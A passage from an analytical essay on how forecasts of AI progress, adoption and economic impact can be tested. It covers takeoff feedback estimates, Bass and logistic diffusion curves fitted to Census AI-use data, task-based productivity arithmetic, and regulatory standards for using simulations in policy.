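
Almost nobody has measured the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so the paper calculates how strong it would need to be. Each extra point of capability would have to increase research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that level, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1 per cent, just enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than 15 per cent more productive.

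Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real figure is 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic staff have more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. An increase of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points gives a factor of about four. The researchers conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself at present but is getting stronger.

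They describe the calculation as very rough, and its errors could go either way. The fourfold gain comes from employees' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making engineers four times as productive would not make research four times as productive. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent. The employee survey also appeared with the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a different system from the one whose score they used.

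However, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on how much one more point adds now. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each early point would have added about 6 per cent and each recent one about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast software efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from several studies. The table applies their method to four of these estimates, assuming in each case that research effort grows threefold a year.

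| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

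The method also makes structural assumptions that can't be checked against the data. It measures the return to research from years in which people did most of the work and efficiency grew steadily, then applies that number to a period when AI would do the work and growth would speed up, so Lucas's warning about fitted numbers applies. It also assumes that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training computation does. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent software improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, better software might soon stop helping unless companies also kept enlarging their training runs.

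Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that training an AI takes two processes, each costing $50 million, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may speed up on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does in the rest of the economy.

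In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises the practice of adding up all research labour into one quantity, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress lets AI do a larger share of research tasks and, separately, lets a given number of computers do more work on the tasks that AI can already do. Neither effect can replace the other. If AI can do only some tasks, the people doing the rest limit progress, however many copies of the AI are running. If AI can do nearly all of them but the number of copies doesn't grow, each task gets too few copies. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on the slower of the two effects.

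Tadepalli gives each effect a score that has to exceed 1. The share of tasks scores 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency scores 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the draws. The result depended mostly on how fast software efficiency is growing. Progress kept accelerating in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

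This is consistent with the 9 per cent estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if both effects continued at their recent rates. Tadepalli's model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is not the overall probability of a takeoff. Both calibrations depend heavily on the same badly measured number, the growth rate of software efficiency, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

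AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable AI improves the research productivity of the people using it. The trial would measure the weakest step in their calculation by intervening on it, which matching past trends cannot do. A more expensive experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to find out how far one can replace the other. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers or both.

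### Whether a flawed model helps people decide

titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on models with so little theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters had answered in their first reply that theirs was still the "least bad" model of AI timelines available, and in the later one AI Futures Project developed the defence. People can't avoid relying on some forecast. A student deciding whether to go to law school is betting that lawyers will still be in demand for many years, whether or not she has thought about AI. If the alternative is intuition alone, the forecasters argue, intuition combined with a model is better. A published model also lets other people find its mistakes, as titotal did.

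Critics replied that even the best available model may not be good enough to use. Paul Samuelson predicted for years in his economics textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and readers would have been less misled with no formal forecast at all. A model can also make intuitions look like measurements. Much of the AI 2027 timelines model consisted of the forecasters' own guesses, and Lifland has accepted that readers could have thought it was based mainly on trends in data. Someone who trusts the forecasters' judgement may reasonably give those guesses some weight, but running them through a simulation doesn't make them independent evidence.

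titotal's alternative was to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but pointed out that the advice is hard to follow without any probabilities. Someone who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000 years should plan very differently from someone who gives even a little weight to the short forecasts common in AI companies. One way to combine the two positions is to use many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and to give each of them limited weight.

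How much a model's flaws matter depends on the decision. Suppose the law student would change her plans only if the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were above 40 per cent. The original model put that chance at 55 per cent and the revised one put it at 30 per cent, so if she had relied on the original, she would have changed her plans because of faults that the group later corrected. A friend who would change his plans at 10 per cent would have done so under either version. The model would have been useful to him despite its errors, unless he had reason to think the true chance was below 10 per cent, as it could be if the accelerating curve is wrong.

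## Testing models of AI diffusion and deployment

Researchers can compare diffusion models with real records of adoption, because they have watched many products spread and the US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. No such records exist for an AI takeoff, which nobody has yet seen. Deployment models add further steps, from using AI to working faster and from working faster to producing more, and researchers have tested only some of these.

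### The logistic curve and the Bass model

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The simplest equation for this S-shaped pattern is the logistic curve:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F/K)

F is the share of people or firms using the product, K is the ceiling that F approaches, and r sets the speed. While F is small, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. It gains the most percentage points per year when it reaches half of K, and then it levels off.

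Marketing researchers usually prefer a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. His equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is now the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far. The first bracket gives the rate at which the remaining buyers adopt. The coefficient p, which Bass associated with innovation, is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on anyone else. The coefficient q, which he associated with imitation, measures how much the rate rises as others buy. If p is 0, the equation becomes a logistic curve.

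Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give an example for a room temperature control unit with 16 million eventual buyers, a p of 0.1 and a q of 0.41. In the first year, a tenth of them, or 1.6 million, buy. In the second year, the rate is 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1, or 14.1 per cent of the remaining 14.4 million, so sales rise to about 2 million. Sales peak at about 2.5 million in the fourth year and then fall, even though the rate keeps rising, because fewer people are left to buy.

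Bass's model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when he applied it to past data on eleven products. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the same pattern has since recurred for many products in many countries. But Lilien and colleagues warn that most of the records come from products that succeeded, so a forecaster who borrows the model's coefficients, p and q, from them will be too optimistic about a new product. Estimating the coefficients from the new product's own sales takes several observations, and by then the company has already made its main investments.

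The names "innovation" and "imitation" also imply reasons why people buy, and a good fit doesn't test those reasons. A later version of the model multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor that depends on the percentage changes in price and advertising. Suppose the price falls by 10 per cent every year, and each 1 per cent cut speeds up adoption by 2 per cent. The factor is then 1.2 every year. If the true coefficients of innovation and imitation, p and q, are 0.05 and 0.30, a modeller who ignores the price will estimate 0.06 and 0.36 and get exactly the same curve. Bass and two colleagues gave this explanation in 1994 for why his original model fits so well without prices or advertising. If the seller stops cutting the price, adoption will slow by a sixth, but the model without prices won't predict the change.

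### Two curves through the Census data

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks US firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The original question was about AI "in producing goods or services". According to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 3.7 per cent of firms answered yes in September 2023. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, puts the figure for September 2025 at 10 per cent.

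Many logistic curves pass through both points. This table shows two, with ceilings of 30 and 90 per cent.

| September | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (fitted) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2025 (fitted) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2026 | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| 2030 | 27.7% | 58.0% |

Adoption grows fastest in late 2026 on one curve and in 2029 on the other, but in 2024 the two curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that the real share in September 2024 was about 5.7 per cent, so each curve's error was larger than the difference between the curves. This is another case of equifinality, and it arises because the data cover only the early part of the curve, where the ceiling has almost no effect.

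The choice of ceiling hardly affects a forecast for September 2026, but it matters a lot when planning a retraining programme for 2030.

### When the question changes

Nobody can check either forecast for 2026, because the Census Bureau stopped asking the original question in November 2025. It now asks about AI use in "any of its business functions", which includes tasks such as drafting emails. The share of firms answering yes was 17.3 per cent in mid-November, against about 10 per cent two months earlier. Most of that jump presumably came from the wording. Joining the two series and fitting a curve with a ceiling of 90 per cent would make adoption appear to spread about a third faster than it did within either series.

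The newer series is more informative about the ceiling because adoption has risen further. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The table below compares curves that pass through the first and last figures at their halfway point, in late April.

| | Share using AI in late April 2026 |
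|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling of 30% | 21.4% |
| Curve with a ceiling of 60% | 20.8% |
| Curve with a ceiling of 90% | 20.7% |
| Exponential growth, no ceiling | 20.6% |
| Census survey | 19.5% to 19.8% |

With a ceiling of 30 per cent, growth should already have been slowing, but it sped up, so that ceiling now looks too low for the broader question. The other three curves are too close together to tell apart, especially as the survey figures are noisy. Early in 2026, for example, the share fell by 1.4 points from one survey to the next and then recovered.

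Differences between firms are also evidence against a low ceiling. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that by October about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. Small firms might follow the large ones, or they might level off much lower. A single curve for all firms can't represent that difference.

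The wording changed again in October 2026, when the Census Bureau, after an executive order renamed the technology, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent in the next survey, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from about 27 to 28 per cent. Whether adoption fell or rose that fortnight therefore depends on how the analyst treats the firms that didn't know. The latest figure in Kent Applied's table, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0 per cent.

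Even with a fixed wording, a forecaster has to decide what to count. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the gaps arise mainly because large firms use AI more and employ most people. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18 per cent rose only to 32, which leaves most of the gap between 18 and 78 unexplained. The rest probably reflects what respondents count as using AI, and who responds. The Census Bureau contacts 200,000 firms each time, and only about 20,000 reply.

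### Asking firms what they plan to do

A diffusion model should at least beat a simple baseline. The Census survey provides one, because firms also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. Their answers give a forecast without using an adoption curve, a ceiling or a coefficient of imitation.

Its record is short but improving. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, a little over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21 per cent were.

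The same paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. Firms could therefore forecast whether they would use AI without reliably predicting what it would do for them.

### How a new antibiotic spread among doctors

The best-known test of a diffusion mechanism concerns how doctors came to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied its adoption by 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. Their study, *Medical Innovation*, became the standard evidence that new products spread by social contagion, meaning that people adopt something partly because others they know have adopted it.

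Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the contagion was an illusion. They first argued that doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion of the new drug, because doctors already knew three similar antibiotics, could see within days whether the new one worked, and paid no extra for its milder side effects.

The doctors had also heard about tetracycline from its manufacturer. Lederle, which launched the drug in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year, about two a week. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent out sales representatives. When asked what had first influenced them, 57 per cent of the doctors named a sales representative and 7 per cent a colleague.

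Van den Bulte and Lilien then collected data on the advertising and added it to a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a doctor who hasn't yet prescribed the drug will start in a given month. Doctors had seemed more likely to adopt the drug after their colleagues did, but this effect disappeared once the model included advertising. The earlier analyses had apparently mistaken a shared response to advertising for the influence of colleagues. The paper quotes Max Weber's example of a similar mistake, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are influencing one another.

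Falling prices can also produce an S-shaped adoption curve, without contagion or advertising. Suppose each buyer has a highest price they will pay, these prices follow a bell curve, and the seller cuts the price by the same amount each month. Few people buy at first, then many do, and finally only the most reluctant are left. Total adoption can stay within one percentage point of a logistic curve throughout.

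The reanalysis doesn't rule out contagion, even among these doctors. When they were asked for their last source of information before adopting the drug, colleagues were the most common answer, at 28 per cent, and sales representatives were down to 5 per cent. Doctors may have learned about the drug from Lederle and then checked with a colleague, although they may also have misjudged what influenced them.

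Later studies of other drugs have found contagion. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar and colleagues, 2011) found it even after controlling for marketing, and the effect was stronger when the colleague who had adopted the drug prescribed a lot of it. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption among doctors in Manhattan, with contagion adding about 11 per cent to the effect of marketing. So the mechanism varies from product to product, and a curve borrowed from one product can't show which mechanism is driving adoption of another.

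### What each account implies for a subsidy

Whether AI spreads by contagion or by marketing matters to a government that wants it to spread faster. Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 200 use AI. On the contagion account, each non-user's chance of adopting this year is half the share of firms already using AI, which is 10 per cent. On the marketing account, the chance is also 10 per cent, but only because AI companies contact firms at a steady rate. Either way, 80 of the 800 non-users adopt this year.

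Now suppose the government pays for 100 more firms to start using AI at the beginning of the year.

| Extra users because of the subsidy | Contagion | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 125 | 90 |
| After two years | 145 | 81 |

The benefit of the subsidy grows under the contagion model, because subsidised firms persuade others to adopt, but shrinks under the marketing model, because some of the 100 subsidised firms would have adopted anyway. If the government instead paid to double the number of firms contacted each year, the marketing model predicts 80 extra adoptions in the first year, while the contagion model predicts no extra adoptions.

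Adoption data might never show whether marketing or contagion is the correct explanation. In this example, steady marketing would eventually produce a different curve from contagion, but if AI companies increased their marketing in step with the number of users, the curves would be identical.

Evidence from tetracycline transfers poorly to AI. Firms are probably less sure what AI will do for them than doctors were about a familiar kind of antibiotic, which makes contagion more plausible. AI also spreads because the product keeps improving, which neither account includes. The basic Bass model assumes a fixed number of eventual buyers, but better AI can raise that number.

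A government could test contagion directly, at least among neighbouring firms, with an experiment. It could choose towns at random, offer free AI subscriptions to some of the firms there, and see whether the firms that received no offer adopted AI faster than similar firms in other towns.

### From tasks to productivity

Knowing how many firms use AI is not enough to predict what it will do to the economy. Most deployment models start from tasks, the separate activities that make up a job. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, from 2024, is an early case with unusually clear arithmetic:

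1. AI could do, or help with, about 20 per cent of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each such task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 per cent.

Acemoglu then uses Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small saving in one activity raises total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital together) by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. Here that is 4.6 per cent of 14.4 per cent, or about 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, since the tasks studied so far were easy ones for AI.

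The estimated gain is the product of the steps, so an error in any step changes it in proportion. If firms found it profitable to use AI for 80 per cent of the tasks in the second step, rather than 23 per cent, the gain would be 2.3 per cent. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Where the number comes from | Tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | People and a language model rated descriptions of tasks | Mostly judgement |
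| Share worth doing with AI | A study of the cost of computer vision | Assumed to hold for other kinds of AI |
| Saving on each task | Studies of writing and customer support | Tested, but on few tasks |
| Effect on the whole economy | Hulten's theorem | Proved for an efficient economy, assumed for the real one |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar projection in September 2025. It estimated that AI could substantially affect about 40 per cent of the economy and would raise US productivity and output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. The 1.5 per cent is more than twice Acemoglu's figure, but comparing the two does little to test the steps they share, such as multiplying the saving on a task by the task's share of the economy.

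Other projections are far higher. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap mainly to the high projections assuming that AI will become able to do almost everything people can and will improve itself, while the low ones consider only recent systems and obstacles to adopting them. Acemoglu's 20 per cent came from ratings of what AI could do around 2023. It plays the same part in his calculation as the ceiling in a diffusion curve, and early data can't determine it either.

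### From faster coding to more software

Researchers have studied the time saved on individual tasks more than any other step. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made people 14 to 56 per cent faster, and a 2025 study by METR in which experienced programmers working on real projects were slower with AI. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then, but the contrast shows how much a result can depend on the setting.

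Completing tasks faster also has to lead to more output. Software is a good place to test this because programmers leave public records of both their tasks and their output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose it takes up 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and designing, testing and reviewing take up the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to

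0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can make 30 per cent more releases. But I chose 36 per cent to fit the result, and other explanations fit too. Programmers might be writing more code than they need, or starting projects that aren't worth releasing. A company that hired more reviewers would release more software if review was the obstacle, and would mostly waste its money if the extra code wasn't worth reviewing.

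The gains may also change over time. In 2025 Hao He and colleagues studied open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up a lot, but only temporarily. The code became more complex and triggered more automated warnings about its quality, and both seemed to slow later work. A model that applied the first month's gain to every later year would overstate the benefit.

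These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats 180 per cent more coding as 180 per cent more software, but less of a problem for Acemoglu. If the same staff produce 30 per cent more releases, each release needs 23 per cent less labour, a little below the 27 per cent saving he assumed for a task. The download figure is more worrying, because it suggests that the extra releases may be worth less to users than the earlier ones.

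### From firms to the economy

By early 2026, executives had seen little effect from AI at the level of the whole firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

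This is compatible with large savings on individual tasks. The executives who took part used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If their staff used it for the same time, and it cut the time for those tasks by 27 per cent, each person would save about half an hour in a 40-hour week, or a little over 1 per cent, which a manager could easily miss. A diffusion model that counts a firm as a user after one employee tries a chatbot will therefore be a poor guide to output, even if it perfectly forecasts how many firms use AI.

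The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Researchers can check this forecast by returning to the same firms after that period. National statistics are much less useful for checking such forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent over ten years is less than 0.07 points a year, while US productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one year to the next. The national figures will therefore look much the same whether his model is right or AI has no effect at all.

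Forecasts about jobs are even less settled. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

Chen models how job losses might lead to more job losses. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers have less to spend, sales fall, and firms under pressure replace more workers. New kinds of work counteract this cycle. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast, and lists eleven predictions that could prove it wrong if they fail.

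Adoption in Chen's model follows a logistic curve, so the model has the familiar problem that its results depend on the assumed ceiling. He assumes that AI could eventually do 60 per cent of tasks and that firms will use it for 80 per cent of those, or 48 per cent of all tasks. If the ceiling were 30 per cent instead of 80, the figure would be 18 per cent. He also considers the speed of adoption critical, because slow adoption gives people and institutions time to adjust.

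The link from lower wages to lower spending has some support, since workers tend to spend more of their income than owners of capital do. The link from lower sales to faster automation is an assumption. The mathematics needs checking before either link. Chen concludes that job losses can run out of control if AI replaces workers too quickly, but in the equation printed in his proof, faster replacement makes the system more stable. There must be a sign error in the equation or in the conclusion he draws from it. This is a failure of verification, so data on jobs would not correct it.

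## What standard should apply when a simulation informs policy

A faulty model of job losses does little harm while only researchers use it. If a government sets a tax or signs a treaty because of the model, the model's errors affect people who neither built it nor agreed to rely on it. Regulators of medical devices and banks have dealt with this problem for years, and their rules are a useful starting point for AI forecasts.

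Outsiders often can't tell how far a government has relied on a simulation. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that by the time a result reaches a legislature, choices such as which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure are largely invisible. It is unclear how much governments have used takeoff and diffusion models. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) wrote in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* that, to their knowledge, policymakers had not yet made simulations with language-model agents part of their practice. In published research, it is easier to see where a model's numbers come from and where they are later used.

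### How a judgement turns into a result

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, one country is ahead when both stop. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the country behind could catch up if it secretly resumed. The leader would then have less time to respond, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring. The agreement fails when monitoring costs either country more than it gains from cooperating.

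In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement needs this catch-up time to be at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that after month 18.9.

Several of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. They include a takeoff lasting 18 months, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody restrains development, and a follower that starts six months behind. Gan labels these "judgments" in the table of inputs and warns that they are not estimates. The abstract presents month 18.9 as the result of an example but doesn't give the source of the inputs. A civil servant who read only the abstract could put "about 19 months" in a briefing, and the minister who read it couldn't tell that the figure was based on somebody's judgement.

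Gan also varied the inputs, which shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do matching safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It could never hold |

The length of the takeoff hardly affects this result, but it greatly affects the chance of catastrophe after a three-year joint pause, which is 2.3 per cent with the shorter takeoff and 10.3 per cent with the longer one. Whether an agreement is possible at all depends on the cost of monitoring, which Gan had to assume. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail on the first day.

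Repetition can also make a number seem better supported than it is. If three papers borrow the 18-month takeoff from the same source, a reader of all three may think that three groups estimated it independently. Luo and colleagues write that once an imperfect result enters the official record, later modellers may calibrate their own models to it.

### Rules for medical devices

In the United States, a company can use simulations to help show that a medical device is safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it judges them in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 engineering standard. Pathmanathan went through the assessment steps in the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance.

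The company begins with a precise question, such as whether a metal implant will resist cracking under the heaviest load that anyone expects. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The company then states how it will use the model to answer the question and rates the risk on two scales:

- **Model influence** is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, such as laboratory tests or clinical data.
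- **Decision consequence** is how much harm a wrong answer could do, from inconveniencing a patient to killing one.

The higher the combined risk, the more rigorous the evidence should be. For example, the company might compare its simulation with tests on a single real implant if the risk is low, on several if it is medium, and on enough for a statistical analysis if it is high. The FDA recommends that the company justify this plan in advance and get the agency's comments on it. Judging a model by its use leaves room to switch to an easier purpose after a disappointing test, and reviewing the plan in advance makes that harder.

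The FDA's guidance covers only models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and not models that merely fit past data. A company using it therefore has to start with a mechanism, but the FDA doesn't always require a separate test of that mechanism. It recommends evidence that the program is correct, that the numerical error is known, and that the model can reproduce real behaviour. To show that the model can reproduce real behaviour, companies can compare it with independent data or offer other evidence, including an argument that its assumptions are plausible.

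The FDA has also drafted guidance on AI models used in decisions about drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the draft uses the same two scales and defines credibility as trust in the model's performance for a particular use. Developers could therefore establish a model's credibility without building it from first principles.

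### Rules for banks and civil servants

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. US regulators' main advice on these models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, until three agencies replaced it in April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the new version keeps all three core elements of validation from the 2011 letter. Reviewers examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with what happened, and monitor it for as long as the bank uses it.

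The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* doesn't require banks to check the theory behind every model. For some models, it suggests that comparison with other models may be more practical. As with medical devices, the amount of scrutiny depends on how much the bank relies on the model and for what purpose.

This guidance has less force than its name implies, because regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is one of the three agencies.)

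Some of its advice would still suit AI forecasts. Banks should look for assumptions that several of their models share, since one mistake could affect them all. A government that did this would notice if several of its forecasts assumed the same 18-month takeoff. Banks should also do extra analysis before using a model for a new purpose. If a model depends heavily on expert judgement, comparing its output with real outcomes helps show how good that judgement was. Banks can do this because some borrowers default every year. Takeoff forecasters also depend heavily on judgement, but they have no past takeoffs to compare it with.

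The Aqua Book is a guide for British civil servants on checking the quality of government analysis. A group of officials wrote the first edition after Sir Nicholas Macpherson reviewed the government's use of models. A draft of the second, Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), covers a project from its first discussions to the delivery of results. At each stage, it gives separate advice on uncertainty, on models with several uses, and on "black box" models, whose workings users can't inspect. Officials are evidently expected to use some models whose mechanisms they can't check.

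The two American rules are sensible, but they are hard to apply to AI takeoff. A forecast that led two governments to sign a treaty would have great influence on a decision with enormous consequences, so it would need the strongest evidence under the FDA's scales. That evidence doesn't exist, and the scales don't cover what the governments should do without it.

### The case for preconditions

Luo and colleagues write about simulations in which language models play the members of a real population. They would let these simulations inform important decisions only under certain conditions, and they worry about two kinds of harm.

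The first is misuse. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could help the organisers plan an evacuation, but it could also help an attacker cause as much damage as possible. Making the simulation more accurate would help both of them. The other harm comes from honest mistakes. Ordinary accuracy tests can't catch all of these, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither good intentions nor technical skill can reliably prevent harm, so they propose three preconditions:

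- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. The data that would normally serve to check it may themselves be a product of discrimination.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help to choose its scenarios, outcomes and assumptions, and should be able to contest how officials interpret it.
- Someone identifiable should be responsible for every important choice. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected should have a way to challenge its use.

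The last condition is the easiest to extend to AI forecasts. An outside critic found mistakes in the AI 2027 timelines model after its forecasters had published it. An independent reviewer who examined the program before publication would probably have found some of them. Naming whoever chose each input would also help readers see when a forecast relies on someone else's judgement.

Participation can reveal things that modellers have left out, but Luo and colleagues go too far when they count any difference between a simulation's output and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People can also be wrong about their own behaviour, as the doctors in the tetracycline study may have been about what persuaded them. A difference shows that something is wrong with the simulation, the reports or both.

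The preconditions would also do more to settle who is responsible for honest mistakes than to prevent them. A simulation could satisfy all three and still get a policy's effect badly wrong, because an independent reviewer can't observe the missing outcomes either. If there are earlier trials of similar policies, the reviewer can at least compare the simulation with those. So "no reliable check" is fair for policies unlike any that governments have tried, but too pessimistic for the rest.

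Misuse is even harder to address. Luo and colleagues hope that even voluntary guidelines will work, because few people build or use these simulations so far. But a government that wants to use a simulation to plan deportations, one of their examples, is unlikely to give migrants a say in the design. Binding rules would need a court or another independent body to enforce them.

### What officials at one university could check

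The study by Li and colleagues shows how officials test a simulation in practice. Zhao and colleagues cited it to show how the simulation's mistakes prompted officials to share what they knew. From May 2024 to August 2025, Li and colleagues worked with five members of a university's emergency team, who were responsible for safety at large events.

The team's first simulation had 100 agents, played by a language model, who received an official lockdown message and discussed it online. The team cared about this problem because rumours can spread quickly in an emergency. But the simulation was of little use to them because they couldn't compare it with real behaviour. They had no access to private online chats, and some of the discussion would be among people overseas.

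The researchers switched to the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could watch. Their next version of the simulation had 500 agents in a simplified stadium, and the team immediately listed what was missing. The third version had 3,000 agents, realistic aisles and bottlenecks, and volunteers who directed the crowd. The team trusted this version much more and used recordings of it to train the real volunteers.

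Then the researchers attended the ceremony. More than half of the attendees were students' families and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulated students had all acted alone, so the researchers added families and increased the number of agents to about 13,000. In the new version, an ordinary exit from the stadium took about 20 minutes, which matched the team's experience.

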